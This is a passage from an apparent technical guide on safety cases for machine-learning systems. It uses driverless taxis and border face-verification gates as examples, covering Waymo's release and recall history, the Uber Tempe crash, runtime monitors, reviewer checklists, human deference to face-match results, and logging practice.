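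Suppose reviewers have examined the supplier's work and are 90% confident that the false match rate (FMR) is at most 1 in 100,000. The authority requires only 1 in 10,000. The software then makes 30,000 independent comparisons of strangers without a false match. The method assumes the worst case compatible with the reviewers' belief, which is a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 if they are right and just above 1 in 10,000 if they are wrong. The chances of passing the test are then about e^−0.3 and e^−3, and the confidence that the gate meets its limit is

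0.9 × e^−0.3 / (0.9 × e^−0.3 + 0.1 × e^−3) ≈ 99.3%.

If the supplier had disclosed so little that the reviewers started at 50%, the same test would leave them at 93.7%. The calculation depends on the reviewers' honest initial judgement and assumes that the software and the mix of travellers stay the same.

The calculation doesn't cover attackers, so a separate claim about presentation attacks should list the types that testers tried and record unknown types as an open doubt. Unlike the argument for the taxi, the argument for the gate also needs a claim that a wrongly refused traveller can quickly reach an officer who decides independently.

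### UL 4600 and Waymo's release process

While AMLAS covers one component, UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle, including maintenance, faults, human behaviour and the company's safety culture. The developer has to address a long list of topics, justify any departures from it and submit the case to an independent assessor. Conformity shows that the developer has considered these topics, but the standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or require a particular road test, so a reviewer still has to ask which risk targets the company chose.

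Waymo has published its release process without those targets. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve criteria that the company applies to each release. Six concern how the car drives:

- avoiding collisions that other road users start, compared with a model of an attentive human driver
- predicted crash rates at each level of severity, compared with human drivers
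- improper stops, slowing and stranded cars
- traffic rules
- behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people
- situations in which a severe injury is likely

The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, software bugs, open risks and monitoring on the road. Several of these measure whether the work is complete rather than how safely the car drives.

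Each criterion has an owner, who writes a report on the release. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board approves the targets before the evaluation begins, so nobody can quietly loosen a target after a disappointing result. But outsiders can't check this while the targets remain secret.

The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude driving in dense fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage or divide the mileage unevenly between cities. If the evidence shows only that a release has at most one serious crash per 10 million miles, a cap of 1 million miles limits the expected number of serious crashes to 0.1 while the company collects more data. Zhao and colleagues also recommend restricting a release when evidence is insufficient, with the operator relaxing the restrictions as confidence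 grows.

Companies disagree about whether they can add up all the risks. Favarò and colleagues consider a single numerical total unachievable at present and combine the twelve results by judgement. Zoox (2026) says it updates its safety case before every safety-relevant change and confirms that the total quantified risk from driving behaviour, the vehicle and operations meets its targets. A total is easier to compare with a limit, but it is hardly more informative than a judgement when one part is very uncertain. For example, if the estimate per 10 million miles is 1 for crashes and anywhere from 0 to 5 for unknown situations, the total could be anywhere from 1 to 6. Zoox's approach is more useful if the company also reports how uncertain each part is.

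### Models that drive from images and instructions

The AMLAS argument relies on the stop-sign detector having its own output, but a vision-language-action model may lack a separate output for detection. If a car driven by such a model runs a stop sign, testers may be unable to tell whether the model failed to detect the sign or detected it and chose the wrong action. The model's written explanation doesn't settle this, because it may be plausible but wrong.

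Yu and colleagues therefore base their safety argument on the car's behaviour as a whole. They start with a hazard analysis of nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. For each, they consider what a dangerous instruction from a passenger could cause and what should happen after a safe one. They provide two templates for the argument, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. "Turn left" can fall under either template, depending on whether a cyclist is approaching, so the evidence has to come from testing perception and decision-making together.

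An example safety case for the model SimLingo makes the top-level claim that the model is safe enough to use. The stated context explicitly limits this claim to a simulator in which pedestrians and vehicles behave randomly and the car's only sensor is a camera. A reader who sees only the top-level claim could easily miss this limit.

The hazard analysis also has a gap, because Yu and colleagues don't rate the risk of safe instructions. If a passenger shouts "stop, there's a child", the instruction is safe, but a model that ignores it could kill the child. Analysts should rate wrongful refusals as well. Passengers can also phrase an instruction in countless ways, so passing a test with "reverse" doesn't show how the model will respond to "back up a bit".

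Lee and colleagues also note that when an application is built on another company's language model, the application's owner may not control updates to that model. A taxi developer can avoid this problem by storing a fixed version of the model in the car. It can also add a conventional program that blocks any path through an object the lidar has detected, and make a separate case for that program. This would restore part of the old division between components, although the program would not stop the car from running a red light.

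### A tidy argument with weak evidence

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the relevant dangers. He attributed this partly to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, which had turned preparing the safety case into paperwork to support what people already believed.

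A safety case for a neural network can look thorough even when some of its evidence is weak. For example, a diagram may connect 40 boxes neatly even though one of them relies on only 20 photographs of wheelchair users. Small uncertainties also add up. If the top claim needs ten supporting claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

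One safeguard is to make the team write down its doubts about the safety case. Engineers call a reason a claim might be false a "defeater". For example, if the team claims that the lidar will catch what the camera misses, one defeater is that the lidar may fail in the same fog as the camera. The team must then find evidence against the defeater, restrict the taxi to clearer weather, or name the person who accepted the remaining risk. This method doesn't cover doubts that nobody has thought of.

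Independent reviewers may think of objections that the developers missed. At Waymo, safety experts who did not develop the release methods write the safety case, the owners of those methods correct factual mistakes, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. Waymo (2025) also reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD audited its safety case programme over several months, using documents and interviews, and found that it followed an industry guideline and the international standard ISO 15026-2. This is evidence of an orderly process, but in Waymo's description the audit did not cover whether the taxis' remaining risk is acceptable. Independent review can also fail, as Haddon-Cave found when the Nimrod aircraft's independent adviser had not checked the work properly.

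The most convincing reply is to state in advance what would prove the claim wrong. UL 4600 does this with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits tied to particular claims. Suppose 1,000 taxis each drive 300 kilometres a day and have to brake for a pedestrian every 10 kilometres. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000, the most its limit allows, it will miss about 2.1 a week. The company could agree to withdraw the claim if lidar reveals seven or more such misses in one week. A detector at the limit would reach seven by chance only about once in three years, while one that missed five times as many pedestrians would have about a 90% chance of reaching it in any given week. This indicator leaves out people whom the lidar also missed, so the company needs a separate one for collisions and near misses.

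### Who approves a driverless car

In the United States, no federal authority approves a car model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, and the regulator NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. Those standards contain no general test of whether a driverless system drives well enough, so a company may decide for itself whether its safety case is sufficient.

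States can also require their own permits. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves the vehicles and the territory, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026) shows that the company asked the commission in January to approve an updated passenger safety plan, after the department had approved a new vehicle and a larger territory.

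In the European Union, an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. Regulation 2022/1426 sets the requirements for fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it provided for their approval in small series. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), the regulation defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and uses human driving as the baseline. The review finds it unclear how a developer should address concerns that accident statistics don't capture.

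The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to drive legally and as safely as careful and competent human drivers. It also makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives. The Act depends on detailed regulations. In 2025 the government said it would allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and aimed to put the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

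On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible tests, continuous monitoring and a data recorder, and that the car must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that manufacturers must document a comprehensive safety case. A GlobalAutoRegs report written while the rules were being drafted notes that they rely more on these elements than on strict tests with a pass mark. Approval will therefore depend heavily on how well officials can judge a manufacturer's safety argument.

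The forum adopted the rules under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement, including the UK and EU members, recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country has to implement them through its own regulatory process. So the vote did not end self-certification in the United States.

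A forum official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* said the rules would enter into force in January 2027, which fits the waiting period of about six months under the 1958 agreement. WAM reported in June that they were expected to enter into force in about a month. Officials are already discussing amendments. A proposal of 2 October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

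### Which rules apply to the face gate

The EU's AI Act treats remote biometric identification as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. This category explicitly excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so it doesn't cover a gate that only does one-to-one face verification.

The Act has a separate high-risk category for border-control systems that detect, recognise or identify people, with an exception for verifying travel documents. There is a good argument that the exception covers a gate that only compares a traveller with the passport portrait. If the same camera also searches a watchlist by face, that search is identification. The authority has to classify it separately and shouldn't rely on the supplier's description of the product as "verification".

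Even a gate outside the high-risk categories has to comply with other rules. EU data protection law gives special protection to biometric data that identify a person, so the border authority needs a specific legal basis, and it must assess the effects on people's rights before any large-scale use. The law also restricts decisions with serious consequences that a machine makes alone, which is another reason to send refused travellers to an officer. EU border rules require staff to supervise the gates, and the accuracy limits for the Entry/Exit System apply to comparisons with its stored images. But no authority approves types of face gate the way one approves types of car. The border authority usually has to judge the safety case for a system it has chosen and wants to use, so an outside reviewer is especially valuable.

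### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can ask these questions about either system. A question remains open until a document, a number or a named person supports the answer.

1. Does the top claim name the software version, the place, the conditions and the permitted error rate?
2. Who set that rate, what harm did they derive it from, and did they set it before they saw the results?
3. How many independent people, encounters or attacks support each claim, and what is the highest error rate compatible with them?
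4. What are the results for the hardest conditions and the worst-served group, such as wheelchair users at night or lookalikes from one region?
5. Could the developers have seen the test data, and who checked the labels?
6. Did the tests use the released version on the actual device, with its own cameras and any compression?
7. Which attacks did testers try, who chose them, and which did they leave out?
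8. Do the backup sensors or the officers fail in the same cases as the network, and has anyone measured this?
9. Which assumption would do the most harm if it were false, and who checks it during use?
10. Which doubts remain, and who accepted them?
11. Which measurement would withdraw the claim, and who can stop the taxis or close the gates that day?
12. How can an injured pedestrian or a refused traveller obtain the records and challenge the decision?

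## Operating the system and correcting its failures

A safety case can become invalid on any day of operation, for example if a lens gets dirty, the airport replaces a lamp or a passenger books a ride into a street carnival. The operator has to notice such changes while the system is running and have a dependable backup take over. After a failure, the operator also has to show that the correction removed the fault. Waymo found this difficult after its cars' failures around school buses.

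### Checks that run alongside the network

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a network's inputs or outputs while the system is working. One kind detects unfamiliar inputs by using the list of numbers, similar to a face embedding, that the pedestrian detector computes from each image before giving its answer. The monitor stores these lists for a sample of training images and measures the distance from a new image's list to the nearest stored one. If ordinary street scenes lie 0.2 to 0.4 away and a carnival float lies 0.9 away, a limit of 0.7 separates them. But the list contains only what the network has learned to extract, so if a dark figure in front of a dark hedge hardly changes the list, the monitor will miss the figure too.

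Suppose the developer sets the limit so that only one ordinary frame in 10,000 exceeds it. At 30 frames a second, the camera records 108,000 frames an hour, so the monitor still raises about 11 false alarms an hour. A taxi that braked hard at each alarm would be unusable, and cars behind could run into it.

The developer could make the taxi wait for three alarms in a row before responding. If frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 1,000 years of driving. But an odd reflection usually stays in view from one frame to the next. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 11 alarms an hour form about five bursts, of which one or two last at least three frames. Waiting for the third frame also takes 67 milliseconds, in which the taxi travels 1.2 metres at 65 km/h. A mild response to this monitor, such as slowing down and leaving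 more room, is therefore sensible.

Comparing sensors involves a similar trade-off. Suppose the camera detector and the geometric lidar program each miss 1% of people in the taxi's path, each report a nonexistent person in one frame in 10,000, and make errors independently. The overall error rates then depend on how the developer combines the two outputs.

| The taxi brakes when | People missed | False alarms |
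|---|---|---|
| The camera detector reports a person | 1% | 11 an hour |
| Either one reports a person | 0.01% | 22 an hour |
| Both report a person | 2% | One in about 930 hours |

Requiring both sensors to agree gives the smoothest ride but misses twice as many people as using the camera alone. A compromise is to slow down gently when only one sensor reports a person, and to brake hard when both do or when the object is very close. Both sensors may fail together in fog, in which case none of these figures holds.

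Image-quality checks catch some bad inputs before the network processes them. The gate can retake a poor picture. The taxi can't have a pedestrian pose for another picture, but it can check its cameras against its map. If a camera fails to detect three mapped traffic lights that should be in view, its lens is probably dirty.

The contracts from the section on proofs can also serve as monitors. Because such a monitor usually receives only the network's estimates, it must forbid some harmless sequences, which causes more interruptions. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore use the network's measured error rates to calculate, before installation, how often a monitor would intervene.

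The simplest safeguard is an independent collision check, which ignores what an object is and asks only whether the taxi can still stop. At speed v, with a delay t before the brakes take effect and a deceleration a, the taxi needs

v × t + v² / (2a).

A taxi travelling at 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², needs 11.3 metres to stop. The check could therefore brake whenever a solid object in the taxi's path comes within 12 metres. It will rarely have to act, because a working planner will have braked earlier. The check must be able to overrule the planner, and it must not depend on the network's labels.

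### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system and a human operator on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's recordings to reconstruct what the software did.

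| Seconds before impact | The system's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
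| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could no longer calculate that she was moving across the road. It then predicted her path from what an object with the new label would normally do. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

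The car could still have stopped when its software changed the woman's label to "bicycle". It was about 50 metres from her, travelling at 20 metres per second. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. Under both limits, stopping from that speed takes about 42 metres. A program that had tracked her as a solid object, without any label, could have started braking.

The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, did not brake for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the operator received no alert. By the end of the delay, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and in such cases Uber's design did not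 allow hard braking just to reduce the force of the impact. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. If the car had braked at a constant 7 m/s² from the moment the system recognised the danger, its speed at impact would have been about 17 mph.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the number of operators per car from two to one and rarely reviewed the video of its operators, although it could have. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and long stretches without incident make it hard for anyone to stay alert.

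Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between their commands. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance. But an independent braking system with even half that success rate would have been a much better backup than the operator.

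After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake even when it can't prevent a collision. Uber also turned the Volvo's own automatic braking back on, put a second operator in each car and began monitoring operators' attention. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This is weak evidence that the software would handle a different situation safely, since developers can easily adjust a program to pass a test whose details they already know.

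Human supervisors on board have also failed to prevent more recent crashes. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas* (2026) reports a federal investigation into 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas involving cars from the start-up Avride. A person was monitoring the system in all 16. The cars hit stationary objects, failed to slow down behind other cars and merged into occupied lanes.

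### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a driverless Waymo came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm.

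NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It knew of only this incident, but thought earlier ones likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The school districts soon reported such cases. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six in Atlanta between May and 11 November. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports 19 in Austin since the start of the school year. In one of the Austin cases, the Waymo drove on while a pupil who had just walked in front of it was still crossing.

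On 20 November, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the fault. Waymo refused, a district spokesman told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The company's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said software updates completed by 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers at this task. By 1 December, the district had recorded a 20th violation, which came after those updates.

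Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. A recall of self-driving cars can consist entirely of a software update, and all these cars had already received theirs. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that were stopping or had stopped for a bus would sometimes set off again while its signals were still active. Waymo also mentioned features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, which suggests that these features may have caused the cars to pass the buses.

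The stated defect may not explain every failure. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* dates the affected software from a release of 20 August 2025, but Atlanta's count starts in May. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for Austin's schools, said in School Transportation News that some cars did not stop at all. A correction that only keeps a stopped car from moving off would not prevent those failures.

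The violations continued, reaching a total of 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

One of the January cases had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs the case from video.

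1. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out.
2. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three other vehicles drove past the bus.
4. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another vehicle passed.
6. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
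7. The Waymo drove past the bus, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The car had correctly stopped and asked the right question, but the remote agent serving as its fallback gave a wrong answer that led it to commit a violation. The NTSB had not yet explained the agent's error. Remote agents typically rely on the car's own cameras, so glare or a poor viewing angle that causes the network to make errors may also mislead the agents.

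If an agent wrongly answers "No", the taxi may hit a child, whereas a wrong "Yes" may only make it wait half a minute. A safer design would therefore make it harder to release the car than to hold it. For example, the taxi could ignore a "No" while its own detector still reports flashing lights, or require a second agent to agree. If agents were wrong in 1% of cases and their errors were independent, two agents would both be wrong in only one in 10,000 cases. However, two people looking at the same unclear picture would both be wrong considerably more often.

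The operator can also test its agents by sending them recorded scenes with known answers during ordinary shifts. By the rule of three, 300 correct answers in a row would put an upper limit of about 1% on their error rate for such scenes.

Human drivers are a low standard here, since the other five vehicles that passed the bus in this incident were ordinary passenger vehicles. Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's 23 are a tiny fraction of that total, but its cars are also a tiny fraction of the traffic, so the figures don't support Peña's claim that the cars had become better than human drivers. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers would require knowing how often each met a stopped bus.

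### The 2026 inquiry and the evidence for a fix

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further violation in Austin on 25 March 2026. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to establish whether the 2025 remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that most of the incidents happened after the remedy date. In the districts' totals up to January, most cases came before that date, so the regulator must have counted later cases or cases from elsewhere. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

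Waymo's reply deserves some weight. Austin recorded at least four violations in about seven weeks of school after the November update, or roughly 0.6 a week. There were about 20 weeks of school from April to early November, excluding the summer holidays. At the earlier rate of 0.6 a week, one would expect about 12 violations in those 20 weeks, and the chance of none would be less than one in 100,000.

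However, the calculation assumes that the cars encountered as many buses as before and that someone would have recorded any violation. The second assumption is reasonable in Austin, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but a city without bus cameras could issue no citations even if the cars committed violations. Waymo may also have routed its cars away from buses, which would protect children but would not show that the cars now recognise the signals. Even if a later update solved the problem, the November 2025 remedy was inadequate.

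To show that a fix works, Waymo would have to publish how many stopped buses its cars met as well as how many they passed illegally. Peña mentioned thousands of encounters a week across the country, but calculating a rate requires exact counts of both for the same period and cities. Suppose the cars had passed 20 buses illegally in 6,000 encounters, or one in 300. By the rule of three, showing a tenfold improvement would take 9,000 encounters without a violation, or 18 school weeks at 500 encounters a week.

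Waymo could get earlier evidence from tests with a real bus on a closed road. The tests should vary the conditions that caused trouble, such as approaching from a side street or across several lanes, and include a wrong answer from remote assistance. Replaying the recorded violations is also necessary, but software that passes those replays may fail when the bus is stopped at a slightly different angle. Testers should also check for new faults, such as a car that remains stopped long after the bus has left.

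During those 18 weeks, children would remain at risk if the fix didn't work. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop operating once its software is proven to break traffic rules. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. The district had asked Waymo to pause only during school-run hours, which would have cost the company some fares and removed most of the risk. A company should set such criteria before release, as with the performance indicators in a safety case. For example, it could commit to avoiding school-run hours after a second confirmed violation and resuming only after an outside reviewer accepts the evidence for the fix.

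### Flooded roads and a child near a school

In May 2026, Waymo filed another recall, for up to 3,791 vehicles. The defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), was that on faster roads a car could slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross. The Dallas Observer reported that an empty Waymo had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio in April at about 40 mph.

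Waymo did not yet have a permanent fix. Its interim remedy, according to NHTSA's summary, was to tighten the weather limits on its service and update its maps. Narrowing the operational design domain in this way is often the fastest correction, because it doesn't require retraining a network. But it works only if the operator knows where the flooding is. Later in May, videos showed two Waymos stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company suspended its service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee.

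On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Blad reports that the girl had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car detected her at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph. Even if the car reacted as well as it could once she appeared, it may have been driving too fast beforehand.

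In that comparison, both drivers start at the same speed. With the same braking over the same distance, a car approaching at 16 mph instead of 17 would have stopped or nearly stopped by the time it reached her (17² − 6² ≈ 16²). The speeds are rounded, so this is a rough estimate, but it shows that a slightly lower approach speed can greatly reduce the impact speed. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at the start and end of the school day, including whether they keep to speed limits.

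### The officer at the gate

When the gate cannot verify a traveller, an officer compares the traveller with the passport portrait. People find this hard when they don't know the person. In 2014, the psychologist David White and colleagues tested Australian passport officers on comparing photographs with people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students, and long experience did not help. Some officers were very accurate, though, so an authority can gain more by testing and selecting its officers than by relying on seniority.

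An earlier section assumed that officers at the example gates would wrongly accept one impostor in ten. The gates refuse ten impostors a day, so at 14% officers would wrongly admit about 511 a year instead of 365. The real figure could be lower, because officers can also ask questions and examine the document, or higher, because queues may make them less careful.

An officer who knows the machine's result before looking at the traveller may adopt it. The authority can reduce this risk by having the officer record a decision before seeing the score. It can also include test cases in which volunteers carry borrowed passports and the machine's result is deliberately wrong. If officers agree with the machine as often in those cases as in others, they are not providing an independent check.

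### What police searches show about deference

The best-documented cases of people deferring to a system's result come from police work. These cases involve identification, whereas the gate performs verification, so their error rates can't be used to estimate the gate's. But people who act on a result at the gate are similarly tempted to defer to it.

Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* describes the case of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw large sums of money. A face search based on surveillance video pointed to Lipps, who had never been to North Dakota. The officer in charge appears to have approved her arrest after comparing the picture only with her social media accounts and driving licence. She spent months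 in jail (the article gives four, five and six in different places) until bank records showed that she had been buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Her bills had gone unpaid by then, and she lost her house and car as a result. Prosecutors dropped the charges but can bring them again.

The officer's comparison added little, because a search through a large database picks out the person who looks most like the suspect, so even an innocent person it returns will usually look like a convincing match. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, makes the same argument about witnesses. If the police put the software's suggestion in a line-up and a witness picks that person, the choice isn't independent evidence, because the software led the police to include that person. The article proposes asking what evidence would remain without the software's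 suggestion, and in Lipps's case there was apparently none.

A legal settlement in Detroit made a version of this test compulsory. Police there had wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false face match. Since 2024, they may not base a line-up on a face search alone, or seek an arrest warrant based only on the search and the resulting line-up. They need independent evidence and a supervisor's review.

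In November 2026, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published a report on searches that compare pictures from cameras, phones and social media with custody photographs. Its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls the technology valuable but finds that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a possible match. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, the inspectors also described a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action.

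Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports on a government survey of 779 users of the national police database. A match does not count as legal evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the true shares could be quite different. Still, British police make more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a year, so even a small share of misunderstandings would affect many people.

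The inspectors also reviewed changes to the threshold. In 2024, the National Physical Laboratory found that the database's algorithm produced more false matches for some demographic groups at the threshold then in use. Police leaders raised the threshold, which reduced both false matches and useful ones. They told chief constables about the change, but lowered the threshold again later that month because officers had complained. This is an example of the danger, mentioned in the first section, of adjusting a threshold in response to complaints. The inspectors could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had led to any wrongful arrests.

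### Failures of one-to-one checks

In most known failures of face verification, the software refused a genuine user. Greg Fiumara's trouble at the US border kiosks was a mild example. The consequences were more serious for Pa Edrissa Manjang, an Uber Eats courier in Britain. The app required selfies to confirm his identity, and in 2021 the company removed him from the platform after repeated mismatches. He brought a discrimination claim with support from Britain's equality regulator and received a financial settlement in 2024, so no tribunal ruled on whether the software was biased.

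Manjang was worse off than a refused traveller, who can speak to an officer within minutes. A worker who depends on an app may lose his income before anyone looks at the pictures. An employer or bank that uses face verification should therefore offer another way to prove identity, and should not close an account because of repeated mismatches alone.

Wrongful acceptances seldom leave evidence. A bank may discover the fraud when the real customer complains. A border authority may never discover an impostor unless it later finds the same face under two names or an officer catches the person on another trip. The small number of documented cases therefore doesn't show that wrongful acceptances are rare. To find out how often they happen, an authority has to send testers through its gates with other people's passports, without telling the officers on duty.

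### Retesting after an update

An operator should retest after any change that could affect the system's decisions, including changes outside the neural network. For the gate, these include a new camera, lamp or threshold. For the taxi, they include a new map, different tyres or new instructions for remote agents.

The operator should run the old and new versions on the same recordings, as after compression, including those of every confirmed failure. Suppose the new version corrects 18 old failures and introduces six new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the update is probably an improvement on average. But if four of the six new failures involve children near buses, the operator shouldn't release the update.

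A new version can also run in a few taxis without controlling them, while the software compares its decisions with those of the version that is driving. This tests the new version on real streets without risk. The test can't show how other people would have reacted to the new version's decisions, so the next step is a limited release, with the old version kept ready so that it can be restored quickly. At the gate, the authority can similarly compute scores with both versions for a few days while only the old one opens the doors.

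The people who work with the system also need retesting after an update. If a new version sends remote agents half as many questions, the remaining questions may be harder, and the agents' earlier test results no longer apply.

Requiring regular checks doesn't ensure that they happen. British police forces are supposed to audit 1% of their face-search records. LBC reports that two forces in England and Wales had audited the required number and ten had audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 had sent incomplete information or none.

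### What to log

The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because the car had recorded each label and predicted path, along with video of the road and the operator. Investigators with a log of only the final braking command could have seen that the car braked too late, but not why. In audits of five police forces, Britain's data protection regulator likewise asked for comprehensive logging of face recognition, standards for image quality and regular accuracy checks, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

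| Record | Taxi | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Software, map and settings | Software, threshold and camera settings |
| Input | Sensor data from before and after each incident | Image-quality measurements, and pictures where the law allows |
| Decision | Detections, including discarded ones, with labels and predicted paths | Similarity score and result of the check for false faces |
| Monitors | Every alarm and the car's response | Retakes and failed captures |
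| People | The question, the pictures the agent saw, the answer and the time taken | The officer's decision, its reason and whether the officer knew the score |
| Exposure | Kilometres driven, and pedestrians and stopped buses met | Travellers, attempts and refusals |

Operators often neglect the last row, although they can't calculate a rate without it. The rate also depends on which total they divide by. In a Western Australian police trial of live face recognition, described in Eurasia Review, the software scanned more than 905,000 faces and raised 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The errors were 0.0009% of the faces but 3.8% of the alerts, and an officer who has just received an alert needs the second figure.

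Logs can also do harm. The taxi films people who have nothing to do with the ride, and the gate's pictures would be valuable to a thief. The operator should keep detailed records only of incidents and a random sample of ordinary cases, restrict access to them and delete them after a fixed period. It also has to check that the deletion works. The British inspectors found that officers could still search custody photographs that police should have deleted. A simple test is to search for a picture that should be gone and check that the system doesn't find it.
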